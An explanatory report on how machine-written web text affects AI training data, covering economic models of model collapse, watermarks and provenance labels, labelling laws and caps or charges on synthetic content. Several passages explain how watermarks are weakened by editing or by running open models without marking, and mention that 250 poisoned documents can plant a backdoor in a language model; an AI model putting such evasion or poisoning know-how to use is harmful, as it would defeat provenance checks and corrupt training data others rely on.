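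Cai measures data quality, $\gamma_t$, by how precisely the record predicts the current target. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error.) If $n_t$ is the share of firms that employ people, then in the baseline version

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{t+1}} = \frac{\rho^2}{\gamma_t + n_t\,\gamma_D + (1-n_t)\left(\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A+\gamma_t}\right)^2\gamma_D} + \frac{1}{\gamma_\eta}$$

The denominator of the first fraction adds up the old record, the new information from people and the new information from AI. The value $\gamma_D$ is how clearly the record captures each product, and $\gamma_A$ is the precision of the AI's new observations. The value $\rho$ is how much of the target carries over from one period to the next, and $1/\gamma_\eta$ is the size of the target's random shifts.

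Cai sets the precision of a person's observations at 100 and the AI's at 8, the basis for the paper's claim that AI produces new data at 8% of human quality. The gap between their products is much wider, because the AI's own observations have so little weight in its product. With Cai's values, a person's product initially adds about 160 times as much new information to the record as an AI's product.

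Cai then simulates a sudden fall in the price of AI. Almost every firm adopts it at first. As data quality falls, some return to human labour, and AI ends up handling about 70% of production according to the paper's summary, or about 75% according to its detailed results. At 75%, the equation gives a long-run data quality of about 54, compared with 94 when people did all the work. The AI is then less accurate than a person, and the firms still using it do so because it is cheaper.

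### Why the same model supports a tax and a subsidy

When many AI providers compete, the price of AI falls to the cost of supplying it. Firms that buy AI ignore its effect on the shared record, just as the website owners in the example ignored the developers' losses. As a result, the firms use too much AI, and Cai recommends a tax.

A single provider that plans ahead would charge more, both because a monopolist earns more by selling less at a higher price and because heavy use now would spoil the data it needs to keep its product attractive later. In Cai's simulation, these motives together push the price too high, so firms use less AI than would be best for society. The government should then subsidise AI, by about 11% of the price just after the fall in cost and about 3% in the long run.

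The real market lies between these two cases. Cai simulates three competing providers and still favours a tax, but these providers consider only current profit. The paper does not simulate a few large companies that plan ahead, which is probably the closest description of the industry.

### Where the 8% comes from

Cai chose the 8% figure so that the model would reproduce the results of an image experiment in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse* (Bohacek and Farid, 2023). Bohacek and Farid retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 900 faces it had made, then used the retrained model to make 900 more for the next round, continuing for five rounds. Cai uses the version with no real photographs, in which a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images rose by about 300%.

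The calibration therefore depends on replacing all the real data, the setup in which errors grow fastest. But replacement does not fully explain the result, because when Bohacek and Farid mixed real and generated faces, quality still collapsed by the fifth round, even when only 3.3% of the faces were generated. Removing the worst images didn't help.

Other image experiments were less alarming. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), training on generated images alone was the only condition that made every model deteriorate without limit. One model stayed stable with equal numbers of generated and real images, and another did so with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024), the measure of image difference roughly doubled over six rounds, which is a smaller increase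 than the 300% that Cai calls the most conservative estimate.

The numbers of rounds also don't match. In Cai's simulation, the difference measure reaches about three times its starting value after ten rounds, but Bohacek and Farid ran only five. Over five rounds, Cai's equation cannot produce a tripling even if the AI contributes no new information. A doubling over five rounds would imply that AI quality is about 20% of human quality, not 8%, so the exact figure deserves little confidence.

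A more basic problem is that Cai uses the damage from copying in the image experiment to estimate a shortage of fresh information. In Cai's model, the record keeps all its old data, and quality falls only because the target moves. But human faces did not change during the experiment. Quality fell there because each image model copied the last one's errors and added to them.

The case for a tax depends more on how much past data people can see than on the 8% figure. In the baseline model, people see none, so their work always reveals more than the AI's, however good the AI's observations are. Cai gets similar results when people see 1% of past data, but acknowledges that the effect disappears if they see a large part of it. Many people who write for the web read widely first, and some add nothing new. Cai also notes that AI may contribute much more new information in fields such as protein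 research, and that reasoning models may raise its contribution elsewhere.

### Two other models

Economists reach different conclusions depending on their assumptions. In *Generative AI Meets Data Quality*, Chang, Xie and Zhang (2025) model an economy in which AI-generated data is cheap but causes production errors. They find that competing firms use too little of both AI-generated and real-world data, and that the best number of AI companies is one. Part of the reason is that many firms can use the same data at once, so splitting its production among several companies slows its growth. They still favour government action to make firms combine the two kinds of data.

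Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov (2026), in *The Economics of Model Collapse*, offers exact formulas for policy, but they do not hold up. The proposed subsidy for human data is

$$s^* = \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2\kappa}$$

where KL measures how far generated data has drifted from human data, and $\kappa$ is the weight society places on damage from collapse. For a given amount of drift, doubling the weight halves the subsidy. In other words, the government should spend less on prevention when the damage matters more, which is the wrong way round.

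A second formula gives the best strength for a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies machine-written text:

$$w^* = \frac{1-\psi}{\psi}\,s^*$$

Here $\psi$ is the rate at which the watermark allows detection. According to the paper, the watermark strength equals the subsidy as detection becomes perfect, but the formula gives zero at $\psi = 1$, and the two are equal only when $\psi$ is one half. The paper only sketches its proofs, so it is not clear where the errors arose. It argues more plausibly that a regulator cannot rely on asking data producers whether a person wrote their text, because a subsidy for human writing rewards those who lie.

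### Pollution and depletion

Pollution adds harmful material to the data commons, whereas depletion occurs when people stop adding good material.

Surveys of synthetic text do not distinguish an increase in machine writing from a decline in human writing. Suppose that people and models each publish 50 new pages a day. If people cut back to 25, the synthetic share rises from 50% to 67%, although models publish no more than before. Cai's model is also about depletion. Its AI can distinguish human records from machine records, and machine records never make the data worse, so the loss comes from the observations that people did not make.

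*AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) models AI systems that answer questions directly, so fewer people visit the websites that supplied the information. Those visits bring publishers the income to fund new content and help search engines identify useful sources. If an AI platform gives too little weight to future content, it sends publishers too few visitors, and information that is costly to produce may no longer earn enough to sustain its production. Ordinary search also gets worse because it has fewer visits to learn from, which pushes more people towards AI. All this can happen even when the content is truthful, the AI's answers are accurate and users are rational.

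Data on web traffic partly support this. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that worldwide search traffic fell by 15% in a year, as reported in CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025). UCLA Anderson Review reports that users ended their session after 26% of searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 16% of searches without one. The comparison may overstate the effect, because summaries may appear more often for simple questions that need no further reading. Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues, in *Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?*, point out that summaries can also introduce people to sites they would not otherwise have found. In their model, total visits can rise even though a smaller share of users click through.

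Many people write for the web without pay, such as the programmers who answer questions on Stack Overflow, and AI may lead them to contribute less. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, cites an estimate that ChatGPT's launch reduced the number of questions posted on Stack Overflow by 16%, but argues that AI is unlikely to run out of training data in this way.

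The argument assumes that each volunteer wants the question answered but would prefer somebody else to do the work. Once a chatbot handles the easy questions, only harder ones reach the site, and a volunteer who waits is less likely to see anyone else answer. Volunteers therefore become willing to tackle somewhat harder questions than before.

For example, suppose questions are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 100. With one set of illustrative values in Gans's equations, volunteers answer questions up to a difficulty of 25 without AI. If a chatbot takes over the questions below 10, volunteers answer those from 10 to 29.

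| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that the chatbot answers | none | 0 to 10 |
| Questions that people answer | 0 to 25 | 10 to 29 |
| Total range covered | 25 | 29 |
| Range that people cover | 25 | 19 |

People and AI together cover a wider range of problems, as Gans says, and the human answers deal with harder ones. But in the equations, people always cover a narrower range than before. The change is good for training only if a few answers to hard problems are worth more than many answers to easy ones.

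The model also has no equivalent of Cai's changing target. If a chatbot can answer every question that volunteers would have answered, human contributions stop, and Gans sees no loss because the questions still get answered. But the chatbot would not be able to answer every question about a programming language released the following year.

Gans also warns that a site may close if it loses advertising income and can no longer pay its fixed costs. Volunteers may contribute less if fewer readers reward them with reputation points, or if they resent giving free material to AI companies. The AI companies could pay for answers, but in the model, paying for every answer worth having would not be profitable.

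Pollution and depletion need different remedies. Filtering or limiting synthetic pages can reduce pollution, but it would not bring back a newspaper that had closed or a volunteer who had stopped contributing. Chan proposes royalties to replace the income from lost visitors, along with other payments and audits. Fagan (2026), a law professor, would allow intervention only if withdrawing content is the rational choice for unpaid publishers and voluntary licensing fails because deals are too costly or difficult to negotiate.

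### The case for leaving it to the market

The analogy between data and physical resources is weak in some respects. Copying a web page does not use it up, and developers can go back to older data, such as Common Crawl's snapshots from before ChatGPT, which anyone can download. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that digital information is abundant by nature and that governments should not try to make it scarce, but it also warns that the arrangements that pay for producing information are starting to fail.

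Developers also have a strong private reason to filter, since a company that spends heavily on training will not knowingly use text that makes its model worse. If filtering costs less than the damage it prevents, the company will pay for it without any law. In the earlier example, if filtering cost each developer $200,000 and removed all the damage, the total loss would fall from $10 million to $1 million, and the articles would then be worth publishing.

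Platforms have their own reasons to act. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform on which creators can generate posts at no cost. This leads to too many posts on some subjects and too few on others, so readers lose interest and the platform earns less. The platform can raise its profit by paying creators extra for valuable posts, which encourages more human work without any need to detect AI. This would also improve the data for later training. However, it requires a platform that shares in the income from every post, and independent websites have no such platform in common.

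### Who can afford clean data?

Filtering reduces the damage, but its cost is part of the externality. Checking the 2 billion pages in a Common Crawl release would cost over $130 million with a commercial detector or about $400,000 with an open one, at the prices He and Govindan quote and assuming 15 pages per site. The open detector, however, can miss text from the newest models. A developer could reduce either bill by checking only the pages that had passed its other filters.

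A large AI company can afford an expensive detector or build its own, while a university probably can't. Companies that keep their filtered data secret also repeat one another's work. If five developers each spend $10 million cleaning the same crawl, together they spend $50 million on work that one of them could have done for all five. Public corpora such as FineWeb avoid some of this duplication, but a company that pays for better filtering gains an advantage by keeping the results to itself.

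Old data also favours established companies, but the advantage is limited because Common Crawl's old snapshots are free to everyone. A company that ran its own crawls before 2022 may still hold pages that Common Crawl never collected, including some that a new competitor cannot collect because they have since disappeared or now block crawlers. Cai lists data, along with computing power, among the main barriers to entering the industry.

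If the five developers in the example were unequal, a provider with a large private archive might lose only $500,000 from the synthetic articles, while a new competitor lost $4 million. The provider would then have even less reason to limit its chatbot's output, and may benefit because the damage holds competitors back.

An archive from 2021 doesn't cover later events, so every developer also needs recent human writing. The owner of a social network can reserve its users' posts for its own models. Fagan calls this platform enclosure and treats Grok, the chatbot linked to the social network X, as the model case. A new developer can download the public web of 2021 for free but may be unable to get last week's posts from a closed network.

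## Would labels showing where content comes from protect training data?

Labels could help developers remove some machine-written text from a crawl, mainly long passages that people copy unchanged from a large company's chatbot. They would miss most short or heavily edited text, and they cannot identify falsehoods that people write. The European Union now requires machine-readable marks on much AI-generated text, but existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so it is too early to know how many of these marks will reach a training corpus.

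### From a chatbot to a training corpus

A provenance label is a mark or record attached to content to show who made it, how, or with which tool. Lawmakers wrote labeling rules mostly for human audiences, such as people who might mistake a fake video for a real one. To protect training data, a label must also be readable by the software that collects and filters web pages.

Suppose a plumber asks a chatbot for an article about frozen pipes and pastes it into a website. The website keeps the words but drops any hidden data that came with them. The plumber could declare in the page's code that a model wrote the article, and a crawler would save that declaration with the page. But extraction software reduces the page to plain text, which removes the declaration unless the developer has already read it. Common Crawl offers both the saved pages and a text-only version, and a developer who starts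 from the latter never sees the code.

A label that survives all this affects training data only if a developer looks for it and acts on it. None of the four labelling laws described below requires developers to check their training data for labels.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose 80% of synthetic text comes from companies that mark it, 70% of that text is long enough to carry a mark, and half of those marks survive copying and editing. A developer could then recognise only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28% of the synthetic text. If $p$ is the synthetic share of a crawl and $r$ is the share of synthetic text that the developer recognises and removes, then

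$$\text{remaining synthetic share} = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

The estimated synthetic share for August 2026 is 23.6%. Removing 28% of the synthetic text would lower that share to 18.2%, and removing 60% would lower it to 11.0%. The percentages for the separate steps are invented, because nobody has measured them on the real web.

A developer may not want to remove all text labeled as machine-written. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, models learned faster from a mixture that was one third machine-rewritten text. But if a label shows only that a model wrote the text, the developer cannot use it to tell a useful rewrite from a page of filler.

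### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored alongside content, such as the date in a photo file. The main standard for metadata about origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Under this standard, a camera, an editing program or an AI system writes a list of statements about the file, such as which model generated it. The software also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the statements and the hash with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature.

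A valid signature proves that the key holder made these statements about this exact file, but not that the statements are true. A newspaper could sign a false story, and a camera could sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing a fake. A missing signature proves nothing, because screenshots don't keep the metadata and many websites remove it from uploaded files.

The EU's code of practice on marking AI content requires signed metadata for images, audio, video and PDFs but exempts free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The news industry's standards body, IPTC (2026), thinks C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. C2PA may therefore help developers who collect images, but it offers little to those who collect text from web pages.

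### Watermarks in the choice of words

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known version in 2023. Before the model writes each token, the software combines a secret key with the previous token to pick part of the vocabulary, say a quarter, as "favoured". It then makes the favoured tokens somewhat more likely. The favoured set changes with the previous token, so no single word becomes suspiciously common. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the sets and count how many favoured tokens a text contains.

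The standard test is

$$z = \frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens tested, $g$ is how many of them are favoured, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary that the software favours at each step. If $T$ is 200 and $\gamma$ is 0.25, a person without the key would use about 50 favoured tokens, a quarter of the total. Chance would usually move that number up or down by about 6, the value of the square root.

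If the text has 90 favoured tokens, the count is $z = (90-50)/6.12 \approx 6.5$ standard deviations above the number expected by chance. Fewer than one unmarked text in a billion would score that high, assuming the tokens behave like independent draws. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a careful tester counts each repeated pair of tokens only once.

A shorter text gives a weaker result even if the same 45% of its tokens are favoured:

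| Tokens tested | Favoured tokens found | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 18 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 45 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 90 | 50 | 6.5 |
| 800 | 360 | 200 | 13.1 |

A developer who tests a whole crawl needs a high cut-off. A cut-off of 2 would catch the 20-token text, but it would also flag more than 2% of human writing, or over 30 million human-written pages in a release of 2 billion pages. A cut-off of 4 would flag fewer than one in 10,000 human texts of 200 tokens, but it would miss the 20-token and 40-token texts.

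Editing a token can also weaken the mark at the next token, because each favoured set depends on the previous token. Suppose an editor replaces a random quarter of the 200 tokens. A token still counts towards the pattern only if both it and the one before it are unchanged, which is true of about 56% of them (0.75 × 0.75). The expected number of favoured tokens falls from 90 to about 72, and $z$ falls to about 3.7. If a second model without a watermark rewrites or translates the whole text, hardly any of the original token choices remain.

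Human text on the same page also weakens the signal. If those 200 watermarked tokens are part of an 800-token page and a person wrote the rest, $z$ for the page is only 3.3. The developer can test each passage separately, but more tests produce more false alarms.

Some text is hard to watermark. A model completing "The capital of France is" has only one sensible choice, so the software cannot steer it towards a favoured word without risking an error. Names, dates, standard legal wording and quotations pose the same problem. Factual writing may therefore carry a weaker mark than a story of the same length.

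A strong result from a watermark test shows that a system using a particular key probably wrote much of the text. It doesn't show whether the text is true or who published it. A weak result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since a model may have written it using another key or none.

The developer also needs access to tools that detect the marks. Companies that sign the EU code must provide a free way to detect their own marks, which IPTC says can be a public standard, software or an online service. At present, a checker has to try each company's system separately. Checking one Common Crawl release against ten companies' systems would take 20 billion queries. Signatories must connect their detection systems by 2 February 2027, either by routing queries through a common standard or by adding a readable sign that shows which detector to use.

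Watermark-detection software that developers could run on their own computers would suit a web crawl much better than an online service would. But it would also help people who want to remove a watermark, because they could keep editing the content until the software no longer detected the watermark.

### Declarations by websites

A website's owner can also declare how its content was made, for the whole site or page by page. This costs almost nothing, works for text of any length and needs no secret key. A developer could read the declaration before extracting the text and store it with the document.

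*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which web pages would state one of four levels of human supervision and carry a signed record of their sources. This would be more useful for curation than a plain "AI" label, because a developer could separate a translation that a museum had checked from a page that nobody had read before publication.

A site owner's declaration of authorship doesn't prove who or what wrote the content. The same paper calls robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away, an "honor system", and declarations of authorship would also depend on owners' honesty. The owner of the linked recipe sites described earlier, who credited articles to invented authors, would be unlikely to disclose that a model wrote them.

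### What the laws require

Four major laws or sets of rules now require labels, but only those of the EU and China cover plain text.

| Law | Who must label | Plain text? | For readers or machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems, and some professional users | Yes, with exemptions | Both |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and people who post | Yes | Both |
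| California's AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers, with later duties for platforms | No | Both |
| India's 2026 rules | Services that offer AI tools, and large social platforms | No | Both |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act creates separate duties for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark their systems' output in a form that software can read and offer a way to detect the marks. Deployers must visibly label deep fakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

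These duties began on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) reported. An amendment gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The guidelines the European Commission (2026) adopted in July contain several exemptions that matter for training data. Providers need not mark translations, corrected spelling, very short strings such as captions, or computer code, but they must mark summaries and substantial rewrites. Deployers can omit the visible label on text if a knowledgeable person has checked its substance, including the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI only for personal purposes need not label anything, but the provider must still mark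 the output. Neither marking nor labeling is required for material published before August 2026.

Freshfields, a law firm, reports that under the code of practice, providers must watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the law.

Several of the cases described earlier would escape marking. The museum's accurate translation needs no mark, and leaving it unmarked does little harm. But many of the travel site's invented hotel reviews would be too short for a watermark, as would 38-word comments like those Graf and colleagues planted in saved pages. The exemption for code would also cover AI-written code with deliberate errors. Thousands of short comments can matter in a corpus, even though a hidden mark on any one of them is of little use to a reader.

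Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no single marking technique is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable enough to meet the act's requirements. The code therefore calls for combining techniques. For ordinary web text, though, metadata is unavailable and keeping a log of outputs is optional, so a watermark may be the only mark.

China's measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels to text, images, audio and video in many situations, and hidden labels to file metadata. For text, the visible label can be a short notice at the beginning or end. People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must check for hidden labels and warn readers. Crawlers can easily collect a visible notice in the text, but users can also easily delete it, although the measures forbid doing so maliciously. Users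 can also ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden information in the images, video and audio their systems create, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. The act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027.

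India's amended rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026, cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video. They require a prominent label, along with permanent metadata where technically feasible. Large social platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and take steps to verify the answers. The labelling duty again excludes plain text.

### Are companies complying?

About 190 organisations had signed the EU code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It does not list xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Those three companies must still obey the law when their systems fall within its scope, but they have to show compliance another way.

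There is no good way yet to check whether companies keep the promises they have signed. Garina notes that there are no widely accepted benchmarks, so providers will at first rely largely on their own tests. She also considers enforcement uncertain, because much depends on how national authorities interpret the rules.

Evidence from before the EU deadline is not encouraging. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. China's internet regulator announced in February 2026 that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content. This shows that the authorities enforce the labelling rule, but not what share of AI content is labelled.

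For training data, the most useful figure would be the share of AI-written pages in a recent crawl that still have a readable mark after extraction. Researchers could estimate it by generating articles with each major chatbot, editing them as ordinary users would, and publishing them on test sites. They could then run the saved pages through a standard curation pipeline and test the remaining text for readable marks.

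### A comparison with the Toxics Release Inventory

Governments have used disclosure against pollution for decades. The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories and other facilities that have at least ten full-time employees and handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals must report each year how much they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures, but the inventory does not limit the releases.

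Investors reacted to the figures. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the first set of reports lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, but disclosure does not explain the whole drop. Other pollution rules became stricter during those years, and companies reported their own releases. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared these reports with air monitor readings and found that measured pollution had not always fallen as much as companies claimed.

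The inventory had an effect because it linked a named company to a yearly total that investors and neighbours could react to. A developer can test a single page for a watermark, but the test does not give a total for what each provider's system has contributed to the web, and few members of the public will ever see the result.

A closer equivalent would be a yearly public report from each large provider. The provider could state how much text its systems had generated, what share carried a watermark, and how often the detector still worked after ordinary editing. These figures would still be an imperfect measure, because much of what chatbots write never appears on a public web page. Outside auditors would also have to check them, given what de Marchi and Hamilton found.

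*Synthetic Data and the Future of AI* (Lee, 2025) argues that the law should encourage AI developers to disclose their synthetic data and how they made it. This would help other developers judge datasets that were deliberately generated, but not unlabelled pages collected by a web crawl.

Like Clean Water Act permits, the inventory covers large facilities but not fertilizer runoff from farm fields. EU law partly avoids this problem for text by requiring AI providers to mark their output, since there are far fewer providers than websites that publish it. This is a little like requiring fertilizer factories to add a dye that inspectors could recognise downstream.

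### Open models and false claims

The software that chooses a model's tokens normally adds the watermark, so a person who downloads an open-weight model can avoid the watermark by running the model with different software. EU law does not fully close this gap. The European Commission says that complete AI systems under open-source licences must comply with Article 50, but models released only as components need not. It only encourages developers of such models to build in marking, and users might still weaken a built-in mark by training the model further.

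The gap matters less if most synthetic pages come from people who don't try to hide that a machine wrote them. A plumber who uses a website builder or a popular chatbot has little reason to install a separate model. Nobody knows how much web text comes from each source, but He and Govindan found that many machine-written sites belong to ordinary firms, which makes this argument plausible.

Website owners are less likely to use AI tools that watermark their output if the mark has consequences for them. A plumber who publishes an AI-generated article about frozen pipes loses nothing when an AI developer leaves it out of a training corpus. But if search engines began to rank marked pages lower, many website owners would look for a tool that left no mark. Watermarks would probably stay informative for longer if developers used them only to select training data.

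Some people will also label machine text as human-written, especially if human text earns more money. The subsidy for human writing in the previous section would have this weakness. Signed declarations help somewhat, because they tie a false claim to a particular publisher. If a newspaper signs generated articles as human work and is caught, developers can stop trusting everything it signs. That risk does little to deter an operator who can abandon one web address and buy another.

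Someone who works out a watermark's pattern could also commit the opposite fraud by adding it to accurate, human-written pages in the hope that developers will discard them. Developers would be less exposed to this if they treated watermarks as one signal among several instead of automatically deleting every marked page.

Labels of origin are weakest against falsehoods that people write. One person can write 250 poisoned documents by hand, and a watermark detector would correctly find no sign that a model wrote them. A state broadcaster could add a valid signature to propaganda.

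A signature that identifies the publisher could still help a developer recognise articles on the broadcaster's own site. But most of the Chinese state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found was on other websites, and a signature is lost when an article is copied as plain text. They found the text by searching for matching passages, which doesn't require labels.

### Certifying human work

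If machine text is hard to mark, developers could instead look for text certified as human-written and treat everything else as uncertain. This approach would not require every AI company and every user of an open model to cooperate. Writers and publishers who wanted the certificate would have a reason to preserve it.

Small labelling schemes already exist. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. Authors register a book and declare that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor uses of AI such as checking spelling. The scheme relies mainly on these declarations and on the legal agreement authors accept.

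Proving human authorship is difficult because finished text contains no reliable record of how someone produced it. A camera can sign a photograph when it takes it, but a similar signature from a keyboard would not show whether the typist composed the text or copied it from a chatbot. A certifier could ask for drafts or a recording of the writing process, but authors could fake both, and the recording would be intrusive. Some authors also need to remain anonymous.

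Audits could discourage lying, but the penalty would have to be large. Suppose a certificate earns the owner of 10,000 generated pages an extra dollar per page, and an audit has a 5% chance of exposing the fraud. The owner gains $10,000 by cheating, so the fine must be more than $200,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. The auditors would also need better evidence than a detector's score, or they would sometimes punish honest writers.

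Certification would probably work best for organisations with staff, records and a reputation to lose, such as newspapers, universities and publishers. They could certify large collections at a low cost per page. A local history group or someone who answers questions on a forum would get little in return for the effort, even if everything they wrote was their own work.

A corpus limited to certified pages would leave out much genuine human writing. Most web pages are on small sites with few incoming links, and few of their owners would be likely to apply for certification. Languages with few large publishers could lose an even greater share of their text. A developer could avoid some of this loss by giving certified pages more weight in training without excluding the rest, but would still need to filter the uncertified pages.

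## Could publication of machine-written content be capped or charged for?

Some platforms already cap the publication of machine-written content, and a government could tax the companies whose models write it. But a tax on all output would have to be very high to deter spam, and it would then fall mostly on harmless private use. Charging AI providers for the total amount of synthetic text on the web would avoid that problem, but current estimates of the total are too uncertain to base a charge on. Florida has held farmers to a collective pollution target since the 1990s, and its results show that shared responsibility is promising but requires a lot of measurement.

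Proposals to limit synthetic content use four instruments, which differ in what a regulator has to measure.

| Instrument | Example for web content | What the regulator must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on volume | Nobody may publish more than three new books a day | Each party's output |
| Required practice | A person must check each page before publication | Whether each party follows the practice |
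| Charge per unit | AI providers pay $10 per million tokens | Each party's output |
| Ambient charge | Every provider pays when the synthetic share of the web passes a target | Only the total |

Rules that require specific practices suit pollution that nobody can measure. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, gives the example of open-pit mines, where it is difficult or impossible to record how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can fairly easily check whether a mine has installed a given technology. Such rules are rigid, however. Requiring a person to check every page would cost a museum with 50,000 catalogue entries far more than a plumber with a ten-page website, regardless of how much harm either one does.

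### When a cap beats a charge

If a regulator knew every cost and benefit, a cap and a charge could produce the same result. Weitzman's paper is about what happens when the regulator misjudges the cost of cleaning up.

Suppose a regulator wants to reduce the share of unlabelled synthetic text among new web pages. Each percentage point is harder to remove than the last, and the regulator expects that after five points, further cuts will cost $10 million per point. The benefit of further cuts at that stage is also $10 million per point, so five points is the right reduction. The regulator can cap the remaining share by ordering a five-point reduction, or it can charge companies $10 million for every point they leave in place.

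Suppose removing each point costs $4 million more than expected. Companies still remove five points under the cap, but they stop after three under the charge because removing a fourth would cost more than paying the charge. Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly the benefit of removing a point changes from one point to the next.

| | Benefit is the same for every point | Benefit falls by $8 million with each point |
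|---|---|---|
| Best reduction at the true cost | 3 points | 4.6 points |
| Reduction under the charge | 3 points | 3 points |
| Reduction under the cap | 5 points | 5 points |
| Loss from using the charge | none | $12.8 million |
| Loss from using the cap | $4 million | $0.8 million |

Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of a charge over a cap:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C^2}\,(C - B)$$

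Here $C$ is how much the cost of going further rises with each point, $B$ is how much the benefit falls, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the regulator's error about cost. In the example, $C$ is 2. If the regulator's estimate of cost is equally likely to be $4 million too high or too low, $\sigma^2$ is 16. The charge is then better by $4 million when $B$ is 0 and worse by $12 million when $B$ is 8, which matches the table. A cap is better when $B$ is larger than $C$, as it may be near a threshold, such as Weitzman's example of the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

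Theory suggests no such threshold for the average quality of models. In the regression model of Dohmatob and colleagues, extra error rises with the square of the synthetic share, so adding a percentage point of synthetic data does only a fifth more harm at 24% than at 20%. That favours a charge, unless the marginal cost of cleaning up rises even more slowly. Backdoors do have a threshold, but 250 documents were enough to create one in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and a cap on total volume would not stop anyone from publishing that many.

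The formula does not include the regulator's uncertainty about benefits. Nobody knows how much damage synthetic web text does, but this affects a cap and a charge equally, so it is a reason to doubt both but not to prefer either. However, if cleanup tends to be most expensive when it is also most valuable, a cap does better, because a charge would lead companies to clean up less at those times.

Weitzman also finds that a charge compares better with quotas as the number of independent producers grows. Under a charge, producers who can cut pollution cheaply cut more, and the regulator doesn't have to set a separate quota for each one. A charge therefore seems to suit the web, with its millions of publishers, but only if someone can measure what each one publishes and bill them for it.

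### Limits that platforms already set

In September 2023, Amazon lowered its cap on new Kindle titles to three a day for each self-publisher, Publishers Weekly reported. Amazon told The Guardian that it already had a looser limit but would not say what it had been, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day*.

Amazon's cap of three titles a day still allows 1,095 books a year, so it affects only people who publish in bulk. Amazon said it had not seen a spike in publishing, expected the cap to affect very few publishers, and would let them ask for exceptions. There seem to be no public figures on what the cap achieved.

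The Authors Guild (2023) noted that the cap followed a disclosure rule introduced earlier that month. Self-publishers must tell Amazon if a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations. Publishers Weekly reported that this applies even if they substantially edited the material afterwards, although Amazon treats "AI-assisted" work separately. The disclosure goes to Amazon, so it does not help developers filter a web crawl.

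Google uses search rankings to discourage mass-produced content. Since March 2024 its spam policy has covered "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search results, whether people or machines write them. In April 2024 Google said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. The figure is Google's own and doesn't measure how much of this content is on the web.

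Wikipedia's volunteer editors require human review of machine-written text. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs of unchecked chatbot output, such as references that do not exist. Editors can still use a model for some tasks if they check the facts and sources.

On music platforms, the number of uploads is a poor measure of what people hear. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported receiving about 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of uploads, but they accounted for less than 3% of streams, according to the essay *Taxing the Slop*. Deezer labels the tracks it detects and leaves them out of its recommendations, but it does not cap uploads.

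| Platform | Main measure | Effect on the data commons |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cap on new titles | Small, because crawlers cannot openly read most books on sale |
| Google | Removal or lower ranking in search | Indirect: bulk pages earn less, but stay online |
| Wikipedia | Human review, with quick deletion | Direct, because developers train on its text |
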